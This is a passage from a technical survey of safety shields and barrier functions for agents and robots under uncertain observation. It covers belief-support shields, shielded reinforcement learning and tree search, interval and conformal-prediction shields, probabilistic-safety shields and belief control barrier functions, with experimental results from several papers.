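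Every region the search finds is winning, but it can miss some winning supports. Junges and colleagues report that it found the largest possible region on their test problems. The method they compared it with, which is guaranteed to find the largest region, finished on only three of the twelve problems within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The new search finished on all twelve, taking at most 753 seconds on each with one laptop core. The largest problem had about 13,000 states, and another had nearly 10²⁶ supports.

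### Learning behind a shield

A shield can give the learning algorithm a list of allowed actions, or it can wait for the agent to choose and replace any unsafe action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes replacement as easier to add to an existing algorithm, but replacement can mislead the learner. If the drone proposes moving forward and the shield substitutes moving back, the algorithm should credit the resulting reward to moving back, because otherwise the drone learns that moving forward is harmless.

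Carr and colleagues used a list of allowed actions in experiments with five learning algorithms and six grid worlds. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it. In Refuel, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery must reach the far corner without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In Evade and Avoid, the agent must reach a goal without meeting other robots. In Intercept, it must catch a robot before it escapes, and in Rocks, it must collect valuable rocks and leave dangerous ones. Computing the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds. Over 5,000 episodes, REINFORCE broke the rules 3,153 times without a shield and never with one.

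The shield also made learning faster in most of these worlds. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it can't crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. A shielded learner therefore gets the reward for success from the start of training, when an unshielded learner would almost always fail.

In one run, an unshielded agent was unsure of its position. DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action, had given south a value of 784 and west, the next best move, 733. South was much the better choice from some of the cells the agent could have been in, but it risked a trap from another. Without a shield, which would have blocked the move, the agent went south twice and hit a trap, for a penalty of 1,000.

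An agent that is given the shield's information still needs the shield. In one comparison on Obstacle, an unshielded agent received its observation, the belief support and the list of actions that a shield would allow, yet it did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. The support did help when added to a shield. Shielded REINFORCE took roughly 2,000 episodes to learn Obstacle from observations alone, and far fewer when it also received the support.

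In Evade, the shield hardly improved the reward. It seldom restricted the agent, which could usually find an equally good move or scan the grid to narrow down where the other robot was. The collisions the shield prevented were also unlikely, so the unshielded agent rarely collided when it took risks. This explanation fits Junges and colleagues' counts, in which about 90% of all supports are winning in this version of Evade, compared with about 4% in Obstacle.

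A shield alone doesn't ensure that the agent reaches its goal. In Evade, a random policy reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. Junges and colleagues prove that a shielded agent reaches the goal with probability one if its policy is fair, meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action in any support it keeps returning to. Most learning algorithms explore enough to meet this condition during training. A finished policy that always picks the same action may not, and the shield would let a drone with such a policy hover forever.

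In Refuel, the shield lowered performance when episodes were very short. The shielded rover turns back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy, so it may need several attempts before its uncertain moves carry it far enough. An unshielded rover can risk running out of energy, which breaks the safety rule, and often reaches the goal in under 13 steps. This advantage disappears in longer episodes.

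### Removing the shield after training

Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield once the agent has learned if the rule is stricter than necessary, or to make the finished policy easier to analyse. In the experiments described earlier, REINFORCE broke the rules 1,867 times when they removed the shield suddenly and 27 times when they removed it gradually.

With gradual removal, the shield is active at each step with a probability that falls slowly from 1 to 0. Suppose the drone keeps proposing to move forward at its original belief, with a 10% chance of being in cell 4, and the shield is active 90% of the time. One proposal in ten goes through, and one in ten of those takes the drone outside the fence. The agent therefore learns from violations on 1% of its proposals, compared with 10% without the shield.

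Once the shield is removed, the agent's caution depends on its reward. The rewards in these grid worlds already discouraged violations, either with a penalty, as in Obstacle, or by ending the episode before the agent could reach its goal. An agent whose reward did not discourage violations would have little reason to stay cautious. Gradually removing the shield therefore also removes the separation it provided between safety and reward.

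### Computing a shield in parts

The time needed to compute a shield grows quickly with the size of the world. In 2025, Carr and colleagues proposed dividing the model into parts and computing a shield for each. A part consists of some of the states plus a border, which contains every other state the agent can reach from them in one step. The border states have no exits in the part's model, because the neighbouring part's model covers what happens after the agent crosses the border.

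At run time, each part's shield receives the portion of the support within its own states, and the agent may take only the actions that all these shields allow. If one part covers cells 1 and 2 and another covers cells 3 and 4, the support {2, 4} splits into {2} and {4}. The first shield allows forward but the second doesn't, so the drone isn't allowed to go forward.

The paper proves that no sequence of allowed actions can enter a forbidden state. This also holds for an agent that has no allowed actions, so the theorem doesn't rule out getting stuck. For example, the robot that doesn't know which of two corridors it is in could get stuck if the corridors belong to different parts of the model. If only left is safe in the first corridor and only right is safe in the second, no action is safe in both. A shield for the whole model would have kept the robot out of this situation, but the separate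 shields may not.

The table gives computation times for the larger versions of four grid worlds, with a time limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| World | States | Whole model (seconds) | In parts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 | 150 |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 860 |
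| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Evade, 10 × 10 | 16,391 | timed out | 1,609 |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 |

The paper claims that its method handles environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than earlier ones, but the gains in its table are much smaller when measured in states. The largest Intercept world solved in parts has about five times as many states as the largest one solved whole, and for Obstacle the factor is 1.6. The method also solved a 16 × 16 version of Evade in parts, but the paper gives no state count for it because the whole model was too large to build.

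Agents behind the combined shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents behind a single shield and 25% for agents without a shield. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs and unshielded agents in 40%. The violation counts for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are the same as in the 2022 paper. That paper averaged over six worlds and the new one tests only four, so the comparison of violations may not cover the same worlds.

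Carr and colleagues divided the worlds by hand, mostly into quadrants. They suggest that an algorithm could instead look for groups of states with few connections between them. Methods for several agents, which a later section covers, can divide the problem by agent.

### Shields in a tree search

Shields can also restrict a planner. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds them to POMCP, the tree search that CC-POMCP extends with a cost limit. The simpler version checks each action at the root before the search begins and removes those that could lead to a losing support. The other version also checks every action tried during the simulations and removes unsafe ones throughout the tree.

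If the planner applies the shield only at the root, it can misjudge the actions that remain. At {2, 3}, the shield lets the drone go forward. Further down the tree, some simulations go forward again from {3, 4} and collect a reward. The shield will block the real drone's second move, so the estimates for the first move include rewards the drone will never earn.

Sheng and colleagues also computed shields in parts, with an extra check at the borders. They start with the room that contains the goal and find its winning region. In a neighbouring room, an exit counts as a goal only if it leads into a support known to be winning. The process continues from room to room until no region grows. They prove that the combined region is winning and that the agent can always reach the goal from it. Computing a shield for the whole model exceeded the one-hour limit on three of the nine test problems, while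 computing shields in parts worked on all nine. The table gives results for shields in parts, averaged over ten runs.

| Problem | States | Unsafe visits, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield at the root | Reward, shield throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.0 | 979 | 922 | 969 |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.0 | 972 | 963 | 980 |
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
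| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 272 | 20.4 | 861 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1,200,000 | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

None of the shielded planners visited an unsafe state in any of these tests. Shielding throughout the tree earned more reward than shielding at the root on every problem, and more than the planner without a shield on six of the nine. The main exception was the largest problem, where it earned about half as much as the unshielded planner. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000, so the negative rewards in the table suggest that those planners seldom reached it. Every shielded planner in the table took less than 1.5 seconds per decision.

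The planner checks a set of particles instead of the exact support, so the guarantee is weaker than these results may suggest. The particles can miss an improbable dangerous state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on a large number of particles, 10,000 in their tests. A planner could remove the risk at the root by tracking the exact support alongside the particles. This requires only the possible transitions and observations, which are already needed to compute the winning region.

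### The cost of caution

In theory, a shield built from an exact model and the largest winning region leaves available every policy that is certain to obey the rule, although these shields are commonly criticized as too cautious. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a losing support, from which no policy is certain to satisfy the rule. Every policy that takes a blocked action therefore has some chance of breaking the rule. As a result, the best policy behind the shield earns as much as the best policy that is certain to obey the rule. Oh and colleagues' result is similar but concerns a filter with access to the true state, whereas the comparison here is with policies that have to act on observations.

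In practice, shields can block more than the rule requires, because the model may contain transitions that never happen or the search may have missed part of the winning region. Dividing the model into parts can also cause safe actions to be blocked. Sheng and colleagues give an example in which a robot has just entered a room at a cell where every move further in risks a collision. Its only safe course is to step back into the previous room and enter again. A shield computed for the whole model allows this, but one computed in parts blocks it because the robot can't be sure of coming back through the one exit that the previous room's shield counts as a goal.

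The rule may also be stricter than the designer needs. When the drone could take one reading before deciding, it earned nothing under the rule "never leave the fence" and 0.74 under a risk limit of 0.1 after every reading. A better shield that enforces the same strict rule cannot recover this difference.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes two demonstrations with simulated delivery drones that bear on the objection, although in both the drone can observe its own position. In the first, the drone must avoid buildings and a second drone, and the shield assumes the worst case, that the second drone is actively trying to cause a collision. Even so, the shielded drone learned in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed, and both ended up with about the same reward. The shield handled the difficult part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

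In the second demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step. A zero-risk shield sent the drone the long way around a building, which lowered its reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with these shields than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

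However, the risk over a whole flight can exceed the 3% or 5% limit, because these shields check each step without counting the risk already taken. They allow an action if the drone could still keep the risk from that step onward within the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. A planner that allows every new plan the full limit has the same problem. The overview describes a stricter alternative that counts earlier risks, but it is harder to compute and blocks more actions.

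## Shields built from estimated error rates

The example so far has assumed that the drone's sensor is right exactly 80% of the time. If the drone instead uses a neural network to work out its cell from camera images, the exact accuracy is unknown. An engineer can only estimate it by running the network on images taken at known positions and counting the mistakes. A belief-support shield doesn't need this estimate, but it blocks almost every action if the network can mistake any cell for any other. A shield that uses probabilities can allow more actions, provided it accounts for the error in the estimates. Scarbro and Mangal built a shield of this kind and compared it with simpler ones.

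### How much a test set reveals

Suppose the network is right on 80% of the test images from cell 3 and 80% of those from cell 4. If the chance of being in cell 4 is initially 10%, a reading of "3" lowers the estimated risk of going forward to 0.027. This estimate would be the same with ten images per cell as with a thousand, although ten images give a much less reliable measure of the true accuracy. Scarbro and Mangal use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contain the true proportion with at least the chosen probability at any sample size. The table gives 95% intervals and the highest risk consistent with them.

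| Test images per cell | Correct | Interval for the accuracy | Highest risk of going forward after "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.031 |

With ten images, the network might be wrong more often than right, so a reading of "3" could make cell 4 more likely. If going forward must be safe with probability at least 0.95, the shield should block it in the first row and allow it in the other two. A shield that used the estimate of 0.027 would allow it in all three.

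A complete model needs one interval for every pair of state and reading. The chance that at least one interval misses the true value is at most the sum of their individual chances of missing. With 16 states and 16 readings there are 256 intervals, so to be 95% sure that all of them are correct, the designer needs about 99.98% confidence in each, which makes the intervals wider. This is stricter than necessary, because all the intervals for one state come from the same images and tend to miss together.

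### From one belief to a range of beliefs

These intervals turn the POMDP into an interval POMDP. The transition probabilities are exact, but each emission probability can lie anywhere in its interval, as long as the probabilities of all readings from a state sum to one. The same history of actions and readings can then lead to many beliefs, one for each choice of emission probabilities.

The designer begins with an ordinary shield for an agent that sees the state, which gives a set Ω(s) of allowed actions for each state s. If the belief is b, the probability that action a is allowed in the true state is

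φ(b, a) = Σ b(s), summed over the states s for which Ω(s) contains a.

The interval shield allows action a only if φ(b, a) is at least β for every belief b that fits the history. The designer chooses the threshold β.

The exact set of these beliefs is too complicated to track because the number of its corners grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens because, after each reading, the worst case can combine the upper end of the interval for one state with the lower end for another. Scarbro and Mangal therefore track a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. The box contains every belief in the exact set, and usually some others. The extra beliefs can make the shield block an action unnecessarily, but never allow one that the exact rule would block.

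After each action and reading, the shield computes the new limits by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The update has three steps.

1. Apply the transition function to the belief. This gives the predicted probability y of each state and is already linear.
2. Multiply y by the emission probability w of the reading. Both are uncertain, so the product u = yw is not linear. But if y is at least L and w is at least w⁻, then (y − L)(w − w⁻) ≥ 0, which rearranges to u ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻. This inequality is linear, and the other combinations of limits on y and w give three more. The program uses these four inequalities in place of the exact product.
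3. Divide by the total of u over all states. To avoid the division, the program rescales all its variables so that the total is one.

Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states, in which the state never changes and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent receives a reading that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest when the old probability and the emission probability in state 1 are at their lowest and the emission probability in state 2 is at its highest:

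0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 = 0.538.

The opposite choices give the highest value:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 = 0.871.

If an action is safe only in state 1, its worst-case probability of being safe is 0.538. The shield allows it at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 0.727 and allow the action at either threshold.

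The box update also allows the emission probabilities to change from step to step within their intervals, which makes it more cautious than if they were fixed. On one benchmark, the worst-case values from the box were on average about 0.05 lower than the lowest values the researchers found in a random sample of possible beliefs. At β = 0.9, the shield might therefore block an action whose true worst-case value is 0.93.

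### The guarantee over many steps

Let γ be the lowest probability with which an allowed action keeps the agent among the safe states when the shield knows the state. If the true emission probabilities lie within their intervals, each step of the interval shield is safe with probability at least βγ. A run of H steps is then safe with probability at least

(βγ)^H.

This bound holds with the confidence the designer chose for the whole set of intervals. It shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guarantee is about 36% over 20 steps, and with β = 0.9 it is 12%. To guarantee 95% over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.997, but the highest value in the experiments was 0.95.

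The guarantee also doesn't ensure that at least one action passes the test. Unlike a shield built from a winning region, the interval shield may allow a series of actions that leaves the agent stuck at a belief where every action falls below β, like the robot that can't tell its two corridors apart.

### Results on four benchmarks

TaxiNet, in which an aircraft has to stay near the centre line of a runway, has 16 states and 16 readings. Its error rates come from a real network that estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. Obstacle is a grid with 50 states but only 3 readings. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has 82 states and 82 readings. Refuel has 344 states and 29 readings, and the researchers removed the readings that would directly reveal a crash or an empty tank.

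A learned controller proposed actions, and the shield replaced any blocked action with a random allowed one. In each of the 200 runs per condition, the agent failed, got stuck or completed the run. The simulator either drew the emission probabilities at random from the intervals ("uniform" perception) or used a set chosen to cause failures ("adversarial" perception). The researchers tried nine thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 for each shield that uses one. The table gives the results with the fewest failures under uniform perception.

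| Shield based on | TaxiNet: fail | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: fail | Obstacle: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Belief support | 9% | 91% | 1% | 99% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52.5% |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8.5% | 86% |
| Box of possible beliefs (interval shield) | 25.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 80.5% |

Carr and colleagues' belief-support shield has no winning support on TaxiNet, so it stopped almost every run at the start. Its model was built from point estimates, so it could be missing some possible readings, which may explain the shield's few failures.

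On TaxiNet with a threshold of β = 0.9, 36% of runs with the single-belief shield failed, 1% got stuck and 63% finished. With the more cautious interval shield, 25.5% failed, 21.5% got stuck and 53% finished. The additional stuck runs therefore replaced failures and successful runs in about equal numbers.

The interval shield's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. On TaxiNet, its failure rate rose from 25.5% at β = 0.9 to 34% at β = 0.95, even though the threshold was stricter. Part of this difference is probably chance, and picking the lowest of nine such results makes a shield look better than it is. In another TaxiNet experiment, the researchers varied the width of the intervals under adversarial perception. The lowest failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single belief, but the interval shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs, compared with 0.5%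 for the single belief.

Adversarial perception was also not a very severe test. The search for harmful emission probabilities scored each candidate on only five runs. On Obstacle, the single-belief shield failed less often under adversarial perception (12%) than under uniform perception (16%).

### Why a sound shield still fails

A failure rate of 25.5% is consistent with the guarantee. At β = 0.9, each action may be unsafe with a probability of up to 10%, which allows a failure rate of up to 88% over 20 steps. The shield is sound in the sense that every action it allows meets the threshold, but it doesn't separately limit the risk of the whole run.

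A lower failure rate would require either better readings or more stuck runs, because the shield can account for uncertainty about the state but can't reduce it. In TaxiNet, several runway positions often remain plausible after a reading, and they call for different steering corrections. In Obstacle, each of the three readings covers many cells with different safe actions.

Whether getting stuck is better than failing depends on the system. An aircraft on the ground can brake and wait for help, but a drone in a strong wind can't. A real system needs a fallback for when the shield blocks every action, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

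The interval shield was too slow to run on CartPole and Refuel. Each update requires at least two linear programs per state, and the programs grow with the number of states. TaxiNet has 16 states, so each update needs at least 32 programs with up to about 80 variables each. A decision there took 83 milliseconds, compared with 9 microseconds for the shield that tracks a single belief. Refuel would need at least 688 programs with up to about 1,700 variables each. A shield that samples possible beliefs was still feasible on Refuel, at 384 milliseconds per decision, but it has no guarantee because a sample can miss the worst case.

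On CartPole, the readings almost identify the state, and every shield that could run completed at least 97% of its runs. On Refuel, the single-belief shield could avoid all failures only by getting stuck in 84% of runs. Surprisingly, the shield that used only the latest reading completed 97% of runs at β = 0.5 and never got stuck. The learned controller may account for much of this success, since a shield with a low threshold seldom overrules it. The result tables don't include the controller without a shield, so they don't show how much it contributed.

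### Shields that use conformal prediction

Another way to handle an unreliable network is to have it output a set of states instead of a single one. Conformal prediction uses labelled data to choose the size of these sets so that they contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In 2025, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues published a shield that blocks every action unsafe in any state in the current set, and it doesn't require a belief or emission probabilities.

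Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with their own on a version of TaxiNet with simulated camera images. The table gives results under uniform perception.

| Shield | Fail | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Interval, β = 0.9 | 32% | 46% | 22% |

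The paper reports 200 runs for each row, but its error margins for the two belief-based shields are the size expected from 100 runs. Even so, the differences between the two conformal settings are far too large to be chance. At 99.5% confidence, the sets are so large that few actions are safe in every state in a set. At 95%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 sets misses the true state, if misses are independent. The shield also combines separate sets for the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and either can miss.

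The conformal shield builds its prediction set from the current image alone, so if the network was sure a moment ago but is unsure now, the shield can't use the earlier information, which a belief would retain. The set also doesn't distinguish its likely members from its unlikely ones, a weakness it shares with the belief support.

### When deployment differs from the test data

A shield can face different conditions in use from those in the labelled data, for example because the policy has changed. Suppose 95% of the drone's test images come from cells 1 to 3, where the prediction set always contains the true cell, and 5% come from cell 4, where it never does. The sets are right 95% of the time on the test data, as guaranteed, but a policy that spends half its time in cell 4 would receive a wrong set half the time.

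Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that test data and later data could be shuffled together without changing their statistics. A new policy can break this assumption, although corrections exist for some cases. Intervals for emission probabilities avoid this problem because they describe each cell separately. For example, if the network fails in cell 4, the intervals for that cell would reflect this no matter how often the drone goes there.

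This works only if the state includes everything that affects the reading. TaxiNet groups a continuous range of positions into 15 cells, plus one state for failure. If the network makes more mistakes near the edge of a cell, and a new policy keeps the aircraft near that edge, the emission probabilities for the cell change.

The emission probabilities can also change with operating conditions, for example in fog or after a camera is replaced. Scarbro and Mangal argue that intervals provide some protection against this, but they cover only changes that stay inside them. Their width depends on the number of images, not on the range of weather in them. If fog lowers the drone's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7, the new value is inside the interval from 10 images but outside those from 100 and 1,000. Collecting more images in clear weather therefore makes the shield less tolerant of fog. A designer could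 widen the intervals or collect images in fog, but would have to anticipate the fog.

Repeated mistakes are another problem. A POMDP assumes that each reading depends only on the current state and the latest action, so a second reading of "3" counts as new evidence. If glare makes the network misread cell 4 in every image while the drone is there, the second reading adds no information. The correct risk of going forward after two readings of "3" is then still 0.027, but the ordinary update gives 0.007, and even the highest value that fits the intervals from 100 images is about 0.019.

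The experiments tested none of these changes in emission probabilities. The simulator always used values within the intervals and drew each reading independently, even under adversarial perception.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

The interval shield assumes an unreliable sensor but exactly known movements. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume the reverse. Their agent sees its state, and the transition probabilities come from samples. They place a Clopper–Pearson interval around each one and calculate the lowest violation probability V that the agent can guarantee from each state:

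V(s) = minₐ max_P Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′),

where P ranges over all transition probabilities for s and a that fit the intervals, and V is 1 once the rule is broken. If V at the start is above the allowed probability p, the data are not yet good enough to build a shield. Otherwise the shield gives the agent a violation budget of p and manages it as described earlier.

Suppose the drone stayed in cell 4 in 100 trials, and a gust carried it over the fence in 20 of them. The interval for the probability of such a gust is 0.13 to 0.29. If the remaining budget is 0.25, the shield blocks the stay action because the upper end of the interval exceeds the budget. With 200 gusts in 1,000 trials, the interval is 0.18 to 0.23, so the shield allows the action.

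At the chosen confidence level, every policy that obeys this shield satisfies the rule in the real environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield is nearly as permissive as possible. If V is calculated exactly, the shield allows every policy that is safe under all transition probabilities within the intervals.

The experiments used two versions each of three tasks: media streaming, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman. Shields built from intervals met the required safety level. Shields built from point estimates often fell below that level with small and moderate samples, although they tended to earn high rewards. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide to build any shield, as in a version of Pacman with unreliable moves. With more samples, rewards approached those of a shield built from the exact probabilities. Each measured safety level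 came from only 15 episodes in each of three training runs, so the experiments provide much weaker evidence of safety than the proofs do.

The method needs many samples. The grid world has 225 cells and 5 actions, so taking 20,000 samples for each action in each cell requires 22.5 million. Keeping safety separate from reward can reduce this number, because the shield needs to model only what affects safety. In one version of the streaming task, the amount of data in the buffer affects only the reward, so leaving it out reduces the model from 44,440 states to 2,222.

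A real drone could have both an unreliable camera and uncertain gusts, and neither of these two shields handles that combination.

### Why tolerating risk is harder than forbidding it

A zero-risk shield with a correct model can both guarantee safety and permit every safe policy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield generally cannot do both when the safety constraint allows some risk.

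Their argument applies to a drone that a gust carries to an eastern or a western site with equal probability. At each site, the drone can take a safe route or a shortcut that is certain to cross the fence. The limit on the probability of crossing is 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut at only one site is within the limit, but a policy that takes it at both always crosses. On any one flight, the shield observes the drone at only one site and has no information about what it would have done at the other. If the shield blocks the shortcut at either site, it interferes with a policy that takes the shortcut only there and is therefore within the limit. If it blocks neither, it allows the policy that always crosses.

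| Shield | Shortcut in the east | Shortcut in the west | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | allowed | allowed | 1 |
| Pessimistic | blocked | blocked | 0 |
| Saturated | allowed | blocked | 0.5 |

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield did not observe it, and the pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. The way it allocates the risk is fixed in advance, and it could equally well allow the shortcut only in the west.

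Heck and colleagues use a log of the agent's past choices to build shields that approach saturation. They begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add the logged choices one at a time. After each addition, they calculate the risk of the most dangerous policy the shield would allow and undo the addition if this risk exceeds the limit. The shield can also learn from new runs, but it may change only between runs. If it changed during a flight, it could approve the shortcut in the east on flights that go east and in the west on flights that go west, so the drone would always cross.

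In a simulated drone delivery task, an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 0.24. With a risk limit of 0.2, the shield built from a log allowed 66% of the agent's choices at a risk of 0.20, while a zero-risk shield allowed 21%. A common alternative limits how much each action may increase the risk, without counting the risk already taken. It allowed every choice, so the risk stayed at 0.24. On a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, its risk was 0.479. But it did better on a larger drone task with a limit of 0.2, where it allowed 92% of choices at a risk of 0.14, compared with 74% for the shield built from a log.

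Heck and colleagues assume a known model and a visible state, but their results help explain why the interval shield's guarantee is weak. Its threshold β also limits the risk of each step without counting earlier risk. When γ = 1, the shield could instead add up the worst-case risk of every action it allows and stop when the total reaches a limit for the whole run. With a limit of 5% over 20 steps, the average action would need a safety probability of at least 0.9975. On Obstacle, the agent already got stuck in about 80% of runs at a threshold of 0.95, so it would probably rarely finish under the stricter rule.

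## Barrier functions for robots with uncertain position

The shields described so far work with a short list of actions in a world divided into cells. A real drone moves continuously, and its controller sets a speed or an acceleration many times a second. A control barrier function can serve as the shield for such a system. The designer picks a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and a filter limits how fast h can decrease.

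If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control, the barrier condition is

dh/dt = (∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −k h(x),

where the gain k is a positive number. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all. Under this condition, h after time t is at least e^(−kt) times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

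At each moment, a policy proposes a control u_ref, and the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to the barrier condition.

This is a quadratic program, because the objective is quadratic and the condition is linear in u. A computer can solve a small one in about a millisecond. If the proposed control already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the drone's fence is 10 m from its base, x is its distance from the base and u is its outward speed. With h = 10 − x and a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 10 − x. At 8 m, the drone may fly outward at up to 2 m/s. If the policy outputs 5 m/s, the filter reduces it to 2 m/s, but it leaves an output of 1 m/s unchanged. A drone that always flies at the limit halves its distance to the fence every 0.7 seconds and never reaches it. A gain of 2 would allow 4 m/s at 8 m, so the drone would brake later and harder.

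The guarantee assumes that the filter updates continuously. If it updated once every two seconds, a drone at 8 m moving at 2 m/s would reach 12 m by the next update.

Many drones control their acceleration, which changes h only through the speed. The designer can then use a condition on the second derivative, such as

d²h/dt² + 2 dh/dt + h ≥ 0.

At 8 m, a drone flying outward at 2 m/s would have to brake at 2 m/s² or more. If its motors can slow it at only 1 m/s², the quadratic program has no solution. The designer would need a different h that makes the drone slow down earlier.

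### A margin for position error

The filter needs the true position, but the drone has only an estimate. Suppose the estimate is 8 m and its error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A filter that ignores the error would let the drone approach an estimated position of 10 m, where the drone has a 50% chance of being outside the fence.

One solution is to plan for the worst case. Measurement-robust barrier functions, which Cosner and colleagues applied to robots in 2021, do this with one fixed bound on the measurement error, according to *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025). If the error can never exceed 1.5 m, a drone with an estimated position of 8 m must fly as if it were at 9.5 m. This guarantee involves no probabilities, but it holds only if the bound is correct. The bound must also cover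 the largest error that can occur anywhere, so the drone has to keep that margin even where its measurements are more accurate.

He and Tanaka (2022), in *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems*, also assume a bounded disturbance. They design a barrier function and a backup controller that uses only the measured output. While the original controller is running, an estimator calculates how close to the limit the system could be in the worst case. The backup takes over near the limit and returns control once the danger has passed. The method covers systems with one input and one output.

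The alternative is to accept a small probability of being outside. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, define the barrier on a Gaussian belief instead of a position. For the drone's fence, it is

h_b = 10 − μ − zσ,

where μ is the mean of the belief, σ is its standard deviation and z depends on the accepted risk. For a risk of 5%, z is 1.645, so the margin is 0.82 m and the speed limit at 8 m falls from 2 to 1.18 m/s. Walia and colleagues use a stricter margin, which keeps the average of the worst 5% of cases inside the fence. Their paper calls the two conditions equivalent, but a belief can meet the first and fail the second.

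| Treatment of the error | Margin (m) | Speed limit at an estimated 8 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 2.00 |
| Risk of 5% | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Risk of 1% | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Worst case of 1.5 m | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The speed limits in the table assume that σ stays constant, but it usually grows between readings, and the filter has to allow for that. If the variance of the drone's position grows by 0.05 m² per second, the 5% margin widens by 0.08 m per second, and the speed limit drops from 1.18 to 1.10 m/s.

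### What a new reading does to the belief

Vahs and colleagues compute the belief with an extended Kalman filter, which tracks the mean and covariance matrix of the state. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the belief consists of 90 numbers, but the quadratic program is still small because it optimises only the four controls.

Between readings, the belief changes smoothly and predictably, so the barrier condition can keep it in the safe set, but a new reading makes it jump. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the position has a variance of 0.3, the sensor noise has a variance of 0.1 and the accepted risk is 1%. If the belief is at the edge of the safe set, the next reading has a 9% chance of pushing it out. The filter then steers the belief back, but the risk stays above 1% until it returns.

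An extra margin reduces the chance of such a jump. In this example, reducing the chance from 9% to 1% requires adding 0.47 m to the original 1.27 m. Even then, the risk limit applies to each moment, not to the whole flight.

The researchers simulated a wheeled robot that had to drive around an obstacle with a collision risk of at most 1%. The robot had no collisions in 100 runs with the extra margin and one collision without it. A model predictive controller, which plans 40 steps ahead under the same risk limit, had three collisions, as did an older barrier method that assumes continuous readings. With only 100 runs each, the difference between zero and three could easily be chance. The difference in computing time is much clearer. The belief barrier with the extra margin took 1.7 milliseconds per decision, while the predictive controller took 350. But the predictive controller reached the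 goal in 3.4 seconds, compared with 4.2 for the belief barrier, because it plans ahead and a barrier only reacts.

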